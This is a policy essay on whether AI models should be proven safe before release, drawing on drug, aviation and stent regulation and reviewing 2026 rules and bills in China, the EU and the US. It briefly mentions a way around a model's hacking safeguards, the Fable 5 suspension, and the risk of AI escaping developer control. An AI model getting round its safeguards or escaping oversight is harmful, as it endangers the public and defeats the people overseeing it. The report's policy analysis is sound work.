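Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the FDA, received an application for thalidomide in September 1960. The drug had been on sale in West Germany since 1957. She repeatedly judged the evidence incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. By the end of 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. It injured more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the US, several of them injured because the company applying for approval had distributed the drug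 to doctors for loosely supervised trials that needed no permission.

Kelsey had not predicted the birth defects. She worried mainly about nerve damage in adults, though she later also asked about effects in pregnancy. Thalidomide is therefore an even stronger argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer than Hinton suggests, since the burden protected people from a danger that nobody had properly tested for. But her delay helped mainly because other countries had already released the drug. If every country had waited for the same inadequate tests, the birth defects might have appeared later and everywhere at once.

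The thalidomide disaster led Congress to strengthen the drug law in 1962. Manufacturers now had to show by well-controlled studies that a drug worked, the FDA gained more power over trials, and a drug was no longer approved automatically if the agency did not object. The law still used the word "safe", but in practice the agency weighs a drug's risks against its benefits.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the amendments had done more harm than good. Companies had introduced about 41 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Using the size of the market in earlier years, he estimated that about 41 a year would still have arrived after 1962 under the old law, so he attributed the whole fall to the amendments. He estimated that patients' net loss, after allowing for the ineffective drugs they had avoided, was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on medicines.

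Later researchers doubted that the law explained the whole fall. The number of new drugs had started declining before 1962, and it also declined abroad. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the US with Britain, which had introduced milder controls. They found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the US during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the threefold fall reflects causes common to both countries, such as a shortage of easy discoveries, American regulation accounts for a further halving, which is a large effect but smaller than the one Peltzman claimed.

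Some of the lost drugs were also not worth having. The 1962 amendments applied to drugs already on sale, which the FDA asked expert panels to review. By 1984 the agency had classified 1,051 of 3,443 products (about 30%) as ineffective. Peltzman had tried to allow for useless drugs, but his data came from doctors' and hospitals' choices, and doctors had been prescribing many of the ineffective ones for years.

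Critics of the FDA often cite beta blockers, which slow the heart and help prevent further heart attacks. William Wardell, a pharmacologist who had studied the "drug lag" between the US and Europe, estimated in the late 1970s that a beta blocker already on sale in Europe could save more than 10,000 American lives a year.

Beta blockers do save lives. In a Norwegian trial published in April 1981, 152 of 939 heart-attack survivors died while taking a placebo, compared with 98 of 945 who took the beta blocker timolol. The drug prevented about one death for every 17 patients treated during the trial. The FDA approved timolol for this use in November, about seven months later.

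The figure of 10,000 deaths a year from delay is much less secure. The evidence before 1981 was promising but mixed, so some of the delay was time spent finding out whether the treatment worked. American doctors had also been able to prescribe another beta blocker, propranolol, since the late 1960s. Use spread slowly even after approval, and Stephen Soumerai and colleagues found that only 21% of eligible elderly patients in New Jersey received beta blockers after a heart attack between 1987 and 1992. If Wardell's estimate assumed that every suitable patient would take the drug, 21% use would reduce it to about 2,100 lives a year. American caution also kept Americans from being injured by practolol, a European beta blocker that damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens so badly that its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

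Thousands of people may still have died because of the delay, and similar deaths from delays to other drugs would be hard to find in any database. Congress eventually addressed the problem without dropping the requirement for proof. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the FDA accepted deadlines. In 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 had been lost through drugs that later proved dangerous. But in the same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later.

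Some of this history would apply to AI. Requiring proof of safety can catch dangers that nobody has listed, and a regulator with too few reviewers can cause deaths by working slowly. But the 1962 law requires proof that a drug works for a stated disease, and a general-purpose AI system has no comparable stated use. Patients can also decide with their doctors whether to accept a drug's risks, while people defrauded by someone using a chatbot did not agree to the chatbot's risks.

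### Airliners and the billion-hour target

Aviation authorities weigh costs and benefits when writing rules, but the rules themselves set a limit. Under American and European guidance, a failure that would prevent an airliner from flying and landing safely should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

European guidance gives the reasoning behind this number. Airliners had historically suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures, and divided the risk among them:

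1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each flew 3,000 hours a year and only just met all 100 limits would have a catastrophic system failure about once every three years. Modern airliners do much better than this, but meeting the rule does not guarantee that an airliner will not crash.

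Engineers list an aircraft's possible failures, measure how often each part breaks, and combine the figures, rather than testing the aircraft for a billion hours. They rely on backups that fail independently.

This method does not work for software, because software doesn't wear out, and two copies with the same mistake will fail together. Authorities therefore accept evidence about how the developer wrote and checked the code. The main standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software. The developer must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Compliance does not establish a failure rate of one in a billion. The standard's record before the 737 MAX was very good, but computer scientists such as John Rushby have pointed out that nobody can fully explain why the process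 works so well.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led software known as MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The software did what its specification required. Boeing had designed it to respond to a single sensor, and had assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and react within about four seconds. That assumption allowed Boeing to classify a malfunction as less than catastrophic in normal flight, so the one-in-a-billion limit did not apply. A congressional inquiry found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic.

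The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees, as American law allows. Delegation is reasonable because the agency has too few engineers and the manufacturer knows its aircraft best. But Boeing had made MCAS about four times as powerful as in its early design, and an international review in 2019 found that the FAA had not been fully aware of how the system worked. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who did approval work for the FAA reported possible undue pressure. Boeing had also had the MAX approved as a modification of a 1967 design, which made it easier to focus on individual changes and overlook how they worked together.

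The FAA then kept the aircraft in service for too long. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction, and the second crash happened before the correction was finished. In 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over delegated employees and required a review of what manufacturers assume about pilots, but it kept both delegation and the numerical limit.

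An AI authority could divide a national limit among developers, as aviation regulators divided the total risk. Judging the development process could also help where nobody can measure whether the failure rate is low enough. However, DO-178C relies on requirements that engineers can trace to individual lines of code, and nobody can trace a requirement such as "do not encourage self-harm" to particular weights in a language model. The list of possible failures is also much shorter for an aircraft. Aviation's problem with delegation applies to AI too. OpenAI still judges its own safety cases, and an authority without enough experts would be tempted to rely on the company's staff, as the FAA did.

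### Whether moderate rules last longer

The Delaney Clause is an absolute rule, yet it has lasted since 1958 for colourings and flavourings, which manufacturers can replace. Congress withdrew it from pesticides, which many farmers thought they could not do without. How hard the rule was to obey seems to have mattered as much as its strictness, so the evidence supports only a weak form of the idea that absolute rules collapse and moderate ones survive.

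New Zealand set a moderate limit on harm but still approved nothing after 2014. A lenient definition of "safe" doesn't help a company that cannot obtain evidence the authority will accept. The rules for drugs and airliners have done best. Both tolerate some harm and let the authority accept whatever kind of evidence can be obtained for the product. But drug companies and airlines also benefit from approval, because few people would swallow an unknown pill or board an aircraft they distrusted. That may have helped the rules last, whatever standard they set. Four cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

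If a ban's survival depends on how much people lose from it, an absolute ban might last for an AI ability that hardly anybody needs, such as giving the public complete instructions for making a nerve agent. A ban on broader abilities would be much harder to sustain, because the knowledge of viruses that could help a terrorist also helps people who develop vaccines.

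## Rules on releasing AI models, in force and proposed

No government requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model to prove that it will cause no incidents, and none of the main bills before the US Congress would do so. Existing and proposed rules differ in what a developer must show, who judges the evidence, how strong it must be and what happens if it falls short. China's rule is the closest to approval regulation, but it mostly tests what a chatbot will say, not whether somebody could use it to attack a power grid.

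### China's test questions

Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the safety of any generative AI service that could influence public opinion before offering it to the Chinese public, and file the results with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In practice this covers most chatbots. Chinese law calls this filing, not licensing, but the effect is much the same because a company may not launch the service until the CAC has accepted the filing.

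A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets the pass marks. It lists 31 risks, including content that undermines "core socialist values", discrimination, and breaches of privacy or copyright. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions about these risks and checks the answers to a sample of 1,000, of which at least 90% must be acceptable. It also samples 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.

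A model can therefore pass after giving 100 unacceptable answers in the main test and answering 15 of the 300 forbidden questions. At that 5% rate, a chatbot receiving 10,000 forbidden questions a day would answer 500 of them. The limit on refusals is sensible, because a model that refused every question would do no harm but would also be useless.

Passing may be harder in practice than the percentages suggest. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials were questioning the models directly. An employee of a Hangzhou firm told the newspaper that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the process had taken months. Still, the CAC had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025 and more than 700 by the end of that year.

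These figures are some evidence for premise 4, since hundreds of products have reached the market under a rule that requires assessment first. They provide little evidence about how many companies gave up. They also provide little evidence about catastrophic risk, because the 31 risks don't include a model escaping its developer's control, and the rule exempts models that a company uses only internally. China has shown that a government can run a pre-release assessment system for chatbots, but it has chosen a test that developers can pass.

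### Acceptable risk in Europe

The EU AI Act treats high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, separately from general-purpose models. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, checking the system against the Act's requirements on data, accuracy, human oversight and other matters. It must also reduce the risks until it can judge the residual risk "acceptable". For most high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

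The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for some systems.

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and can show that they have done so by following a voluntary code of practice. A developer that signs the code decides in advance what level of risk it would accept, leaves a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it judges that the model's risk is within that level. It then sends a report to the European Commission's AI Office, which doesn't have to approve it before the model is released. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and to order them to restrict or withdraw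 a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, while Meta refused.

"Acceptable" fits the moderate reading of "proven safe", but the code leaves each developer to propose its own threshold. If one company accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster per year and another accepted only 1 in 100,000, both could follow the code unless the AI Office objected. Most of the total risk would then come from the less cautious company.

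### Voluntary testing and state laws in the US

The federal government has no comparable rule. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the National Security Agency decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. That access may not come before public release. The order doesn't require a developer to show anything, and sets no standard that a model must meet.

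Earlier drafts had allowed 90 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. David Sacks, a technology investor who advised Trump on AI, called the reduction "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases. But the government can't learn much from a 30-day test about how a model will behave after a year of updates.

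The states require more, though mainly disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report on each new model when they release it. A company that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But SB 53 doesn't set a level of safety for the framework to meet, so a company that promised little could easily comply.

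New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan (D-MA) describes Illinois's SB 315 as a closely related law.

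### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had launched days earlier. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

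The government was apparently worried about a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain hacking tasks, including finding security holes. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The firm describes the government's action as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

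The government has not published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concludes that the basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used this power to stop sales of chips to particular Chinese customers, but never so broadly. American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export, so an export ban could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco.

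The ban lasted 18 days. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported.

The June order's promise of no mandatory licensing did not prevent the suspension, because the promise covers only the voluntary programme and leaves older laws unchanged. The US therefore already had the power to stop a release, but it used that power without a public standard or a published finding, so a developer that wanted to avoid the same treatment could not know what to show. Just Security notes that the secrecy led some people to suspect that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. The suspension is a poor model for a rule requiring proof of safety before release, but it shows that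 a government can act within days when it believes a model is dangerous.

Two days earlier, Anthropic had asked Congress to give the government power to block dangerous models. Anthropic replied that it still supported such a power, but as part of a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

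### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal for such a process is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would put the strictest duties on frontier developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Each would have to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would see the company's unredacted records and report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Its work would cover models that the company uses only internally, so the bill addresses premise 3 more fully than a rule that applies only at release.

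The bill calls precautions acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. This is close to Hinton's test of more good than harm, and it has the same weakness as a limit. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year but has a one-in-ten yearly chance of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people. American agencies value the prevention of one death at roughly $13 million, so the expected loss is

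0.1 × 1,000 × $13 million = $1.3 billion a year.

The benefits are about 38 times as large, so the model passes on this calculation. But almost no government that set a fixed limit on deaths would accept such a risk.

An unfavourable report would not by itself keep a model off the market. The verifier would recommend corrections, and the developer would have to state within 14 days what it was doing about them. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for offences such as denying the verifier access or misleading the government, but leaves later regulations to specify when a correction is compulsory.

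Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, argues plausibly that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law. But each developer would choose its own verifier, which would give verifiers a reason to be lenient in order to keep clients. The Commerce Department could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, but catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier might keep its licence for years.

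The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. According to Trahan's summary, disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The government would therefore bear the burden of proof, though the standard seems fairly low.

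Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover fine-tuned copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by slightly changing the model and renaming it.

Trahan's summary also describes these orders as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, it might have prevented the secret order to Anthropic, or at least forced the government to justify the order by citing some other danger.

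By December 2026 the bill had not become law, and its future was uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The original would stop states from adding their own duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Unfinished bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, and Democrats will then control both chambers.

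### What the developers propose

In June, OpenAI published its own plan, calling for compulsory government evaluation of frontier models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, would carry out the evaluations. Unlike a regulator with approval powers, CAISI could not block a release, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a detailed commentary on the plan. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

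The rule's strength would therefore depend on how many evaluations CAISI's staff could finish on time. If five companies each released six models a year and CAISI could finish 15 evaluations on time, half of the 30 models would reach the public without a completed evaluation. Khan also observes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, one of the main dangers the plan covers, and that the plan never defines "severe risk". She credits OpenAI with offering one of the first comprehensive frameworks from a frontier developer, but the government would have to do most of the work to make it function.

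Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, has also sought compulsory government review. His Stop Rogue AI Act is narrower and would direct a federal agency to develop standards for the secure use of AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Compulsory review would still leave open who bears the burden of proof.

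Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more than OpenAI did. He argued in Anthropic's June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to "block or deter" the release of dangerous models, with penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue. The test in the accompanying framework is a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Developers would also have to submit their models to independent evaluation.

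In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would give the government a narrower power. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if a judge agreed and there was an imminent risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The government would presumably bear the burden of proof, since it would have to persuade the judge.

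The change from "significant" to "imminent" could matter a great deal. If a model had a 2% chance each year of helping someone kill thousands of people, most people would call the risk significant, but nobody could say the killing was about to happen. The FRONTIER Act also uses "imminent", but defines it to include any catastrophic risk that is already "present", which might well cover a 2% chance. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

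The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or stop a powerful AI system after certain incidents. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill might not have applied to that attack, because it covers only systems a company offers to others and excludes incidents in structured testing.

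The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is much stricter. It would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. The bill is a ban rather than a proof requirement, because a developer could not get permission to release a superintelligence by supplying evidence.

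The table compares the main rules and proposals.

| Rule | What the developer must show | Who judges | Standard | If the developer falls short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's filing rule | Acceptable answers to sampled questions | The company, then the CAC | 90% of answers acceptable; 95% of forbidden questions refused | No public launch |
| EU rule for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Compliance with the Act's requirements | Usually the provider | Residual risk "acceptable" | No sale; fines |
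| EU code for general-purpose models | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | The developer, with later checks by the Commission | Risk within the developer's own limits | Developer must hold back; Commission can fine it or order withdrawal |
| US order of June 2026 | Nothing | The government measures hacking ability | None | No consequence |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework and reports | The state attorney general | The developer's own framework | Fines |
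| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Adequate precautions against catastrophe | A licensed private verifier | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Recommended corrections; government can stop the model if risk is imminent |
| OpenAI's June plan | Evaluation results and an account of residual risk | CAISI | Residual risk "appropriately managed" | Evaluator cannot block release |
| Anthropic's October draft | Test results and independent evaluation | A judge, for any block | Government must establish imminent risk of catastrophe | Government can block the model if the judge agrees |

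The differences matter most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose tests of a new model find no serious danger but are too weak to rule one out. The model would go on sale under Anthropic's draft, because the government would have no evidence of danger to show a judge, and also under OpenAI's plan. Under the EU code, the developer would have to decide whether its own safety margin was wide enough. China's CAC could hold the model back, but its test questions would probably not cover that danger.

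### "Reasonable assurance" and "reasonable care"

California came close to adopting a stricter rule in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered "critical harms" such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. An earlier version would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling such harm. In August, after AI companies objected, Wiener changed this to a duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid that risk.

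Auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence. The term describes what the developer must know about the model, while "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in accident law, describes how the developer must behave.

Suppose one in six of the models that pass the best available test still has a serious fault. A developer that ran this test, followed good practice and released a model that passed might well have taken reasonable care. But it would be only about 83% confident that the model had no serious fault, which is not much assurance when the risk is a mass killing. The developer might have had to wait for a better test under the earlier wording, but could probably release the model under the later one.

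The standard of care also depends partly on what other developers do. The amended bill required courts to compare a developer's precautions with those of similar companies, so if the whole industry tested badly, a court might have accepted bad testing as reasonable. Courts can still find that an entire industry has been careless. In 1932, after barges under tow had sunk, an American appeals court held the tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them.

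Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill in September 2024, mainly because it selected models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which avoids both phrases by requiring developers to publish and follow their own plans. He won a seat in Congress in November 2026 and wants federal safety standards with independent verification.

### The free-speech objection

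A US rule requiring proof before an AI model's release faces a legal problem that the rules for drugs did not. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before anyone has decided that it is unlawful. Publishers, for example, don't have to prove that a book is harmless before they sell it. If software and the text it produces are speech, requiring an authority to approve every model would resemble a prior restraint.

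An authority that can refuse a model for being dangerous could plausibly treat a model's criticism of the president as a danger. China's standard tests chatbots for political loyalty as well as for discrimination and fraud. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who welcomed parts of the June order, told CyberScoop that he would watch for attempts to use the testing programme to pressure companies for partisan reasons.

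Defenders reply that a government can regulate what software does without regulating the ideas it expresses. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that computer code is speech, but held that the law was aimed at what the program did. By the same reasoning, Congress could probably restrict an AI agent because it can break into a hospital's computers. Whether a chatbot's replies count as speech is also unsettled. In May 2025 the judge in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI declined to hold at that stage that they did, and the later settlement left the question open.

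The reply works less well when an explanation is itself dangerous, as with instructions for making a virus. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the ban was lawful.

American courts have allowed some prior approval of speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state could require film-makers to submit films to a censor, but the censor had to go to court quickly and prove that a film was unlawful. Courts are less strict about rules that don't depend on content. In 2002 the Court let Chicago require permits for large gatherings in its parks, even though the permit rule lacked those safeguards.

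Anthropic's October draft fits the *Freedman* decision quite well, since the government would need a judge's approval to block a model. The FRONTIER Act is more vulnerable to legal challenge, because a provisional order could block a model for up to 45 days, and courts generally couldn't review that order until the government had issued a final one. A law requiring developers to prove that everything a chatbot might say is harmless would probably fail in an American court, but one requiring them to show only that a model cannot carry out a major cyberattack would have a much better chance.

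## The cost to innovation and the alternatives to proof in advance

A rule that survived a court challenge would still fail premise 4 if it blocked too many useful systems or delayed them too long. An authority that asks for more evidence approves fewer unsound systems, but it usually refuses more sound ones, because a longer test gives them more chances to fail by bad luck. Everyone who would have used the system also has to wait. At some point, another month of testing does more harm than it prevents.

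### When more testing stops helping

This example uses invented numbers. Each year, 100 AI systems seek approval, of which 90 are sound and 10 have a serious fault. A sound system brings $10 million of benefit a month until it becomes obsolete, 20 months after its developer finished it. A faulty system does $1 billion of net harm if the authority lets it through. Each month of testing catches half of the remaining faulty systems, but also wrongly fails 2% of the remaining sound ones. After m months of testing, the net benefit in millions of dollars is

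90 × 0.98ᵐ × 10 × (20 − m) − 10 × 0.5ᵐ × 1,000.

| Months of testing | Net benefit | Net benefit if faulty systems carry a tiny risk of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $8.0 billion | −$1,058 billion |
| 3 | $13.2 billion | −$120 billion |
| 6 | $11.0 billion | −$5.7 billion |
| 10 | $7.3 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 12 | $5.6 billion | $5.4 billion |

Without the risk of extinction, three months of testing is best. A year of testing would catch almost every faulty system, but it would be worse than no testing at all.

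The last column shows the results if each faulty system on the market also has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive. At the $13 million per death that American agencies roughly use, 8.2 billion deaths would cost about $107,000 trillion, so this chance adds about $107 billion to the expected harm from each faulty system. The best length of testing rises to ten months. Testing for two months too long would now cost less than $1 billion, whereas stopping four months early would cost about $12 billion, so an authority that was unsure should test for longer. If the chance of extinction were one in 1,000, no amount of testing would justify releasing any of the systems.

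These results depend heavily on the assumption that tests eventually find every kind of fault. If one faulty system in 20 had a fault that the tests always missed, the expected harm from those systems alone would be about $54 billion a year in the one-in-a-million case. That is three times the maximum benefit from all the sound systems. The authority would then need a better test or another safeguard.

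### Estimates from drugs and stents

Researchers have calculated how strict the approval test should be for some real products. A conventional drug trial gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever disease it is meant to treat. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) used American data on the severity of diseases to work out what that chance should be. They chose the trial's size and pass mark together to minimise the expected harm to patients, including those who take a useless drug with side effects, those who miss a useful one, and those who receive the worse treatment during the trial.

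Montazerhodjat and Lo's best threshold for pancreatic cancer is 27.9%, about 11 times as lenient as the usual one, because dying patients with no good treatment have little to lose from a useless drug. The best threshold is 16.6% for cirrhosis and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. For prostate cancer it is 1.2%, so the usual threshold is slightly too lenient for that disease. They later published a version of this work with Leah Isakov.

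The same reasoning would let an AI authority accept weaker evidence for a system that reads scans in places without radiologists than for one that competes with good doctors. But the calculation treats the chance that a new drug works as fixed, and companies might submit more useless drugs if more of them passed. It also concerns patients who stand to benefit from the drug that puts them at risk, unlike victims of AI-assisted fraud.

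The FDA has moved only part of the way towards such methods. According to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026), the agency now offers guidance on Bayesian drug trials, which combine new data with earlier evidence. It has offered similar guidance for medical devices since 2010. However, *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes that the first approach in the drug guidance is to calibrate a trial to a false-positive rate, which conventional trials also use.

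The US requires evidence that high-risk medical devices are safe and effective, while European rules long required evidence only of safety. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the US and European markets for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open a narrowed artery, from 2004 to 2013. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, and American doctors from 11. When a stent reached both markets, Europeans had it ten months earlier. But researchers had published a clinical trial for only 20% of the stents sold only in Europe, compared with 85% of those the FDA approved. The American trials were also nearly five times as large.

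European doctors seem to have learned from the American trials. When a stent entered an American trial, European hospitals gradually used it more, and their use of it became steadier. Their use of stents outside these trials showed neither change. Grennan and Town estimate that the best European rule would have required trials at least 16 to 17 months longer, which would have raised the total benefit to patients and manufacturers by 3–7%. They could not distinguish the American rule from the best one.

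This is fairly good evidence that a demanding rule can be worth having even when it keeps out most products. The missing stents mattered less than their number suggests, since the 81% that never reached the US made up only 23% of the stents Europeans used. New stents were also no better on average in 2013 than in 2004, so American patients lost little by waiting. But a more novel device can be worth much more. Byrne and Windecker say in *Regulation of coronary stents* that Europe's early adoption of new devices, such as heart valves that doctors insert through a blood vessel, can significantly reduce illness and death.

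The comparison doesn't show the effect of abolishing safety tests, because both regions required them. Grennan and Town also warn, in a summary published by LSE, against drawing broad conclusions from stents. If AI models improve faster than stents did, users lose more from each month of waiting.

### Learning by waiting or by use

Economists disagree about whether society should adopt a risky technology slowly in order to learn about its dangers, or quickly for the same reason. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make the case for going slowly. In their model, a new technology raises economic growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses. Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that it does, in which case the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After t years without one, the chance that the technology is the disastrous kind is

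0.2e^(−0.05t) / (0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8),

or about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

If the disaster comes, half of the industries using the technology cannot give it up. A sensible government would therefore start with the industries where the damage would be smallest and add the others as the disaster seemed less likely. In the example, the old technology grows at 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

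In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows with the technology's power and future losses are discounted at only 4% a year. A yearly loss that grows at 3.8% forever is then worth 500 times its first year's amount, but only about 71 times if it grows at 2.6%. The benefits grow too, but a delay of a few decades loses only a small part of them. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions. Their main result requires the damage to be at least as large as everything the technology produces, and they say that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

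In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A tax set separately for each industry would correct this, but a government may not know enough to set one. They show that the government could still improve matters by allowing unrestricted use where the possible damage is small and prohibiting other uses until the technology has a longer record.

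Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions the assumption that people learn about a technology's danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it. In his two-period model, people learn by using the technology, and if they use it fully in the first period, they find out for certain whether it is harmful.

To put numbers on this, let the technology bring a benefit b of 1 in each period and do damage d of 4 if it is harmful, with a probability μ of 30% that it is. One period of full use is worth 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.2 on average, so an authority that looked no further would refuse it. But if the technology proves harmful, the authority can withdraw it, and otherwise people keep it for the second period. If the second period counts for a fraction δ of the first, here 90%, releasing the technology is worth

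b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b = 1 − 1.2 + 0.63 = 0.43.

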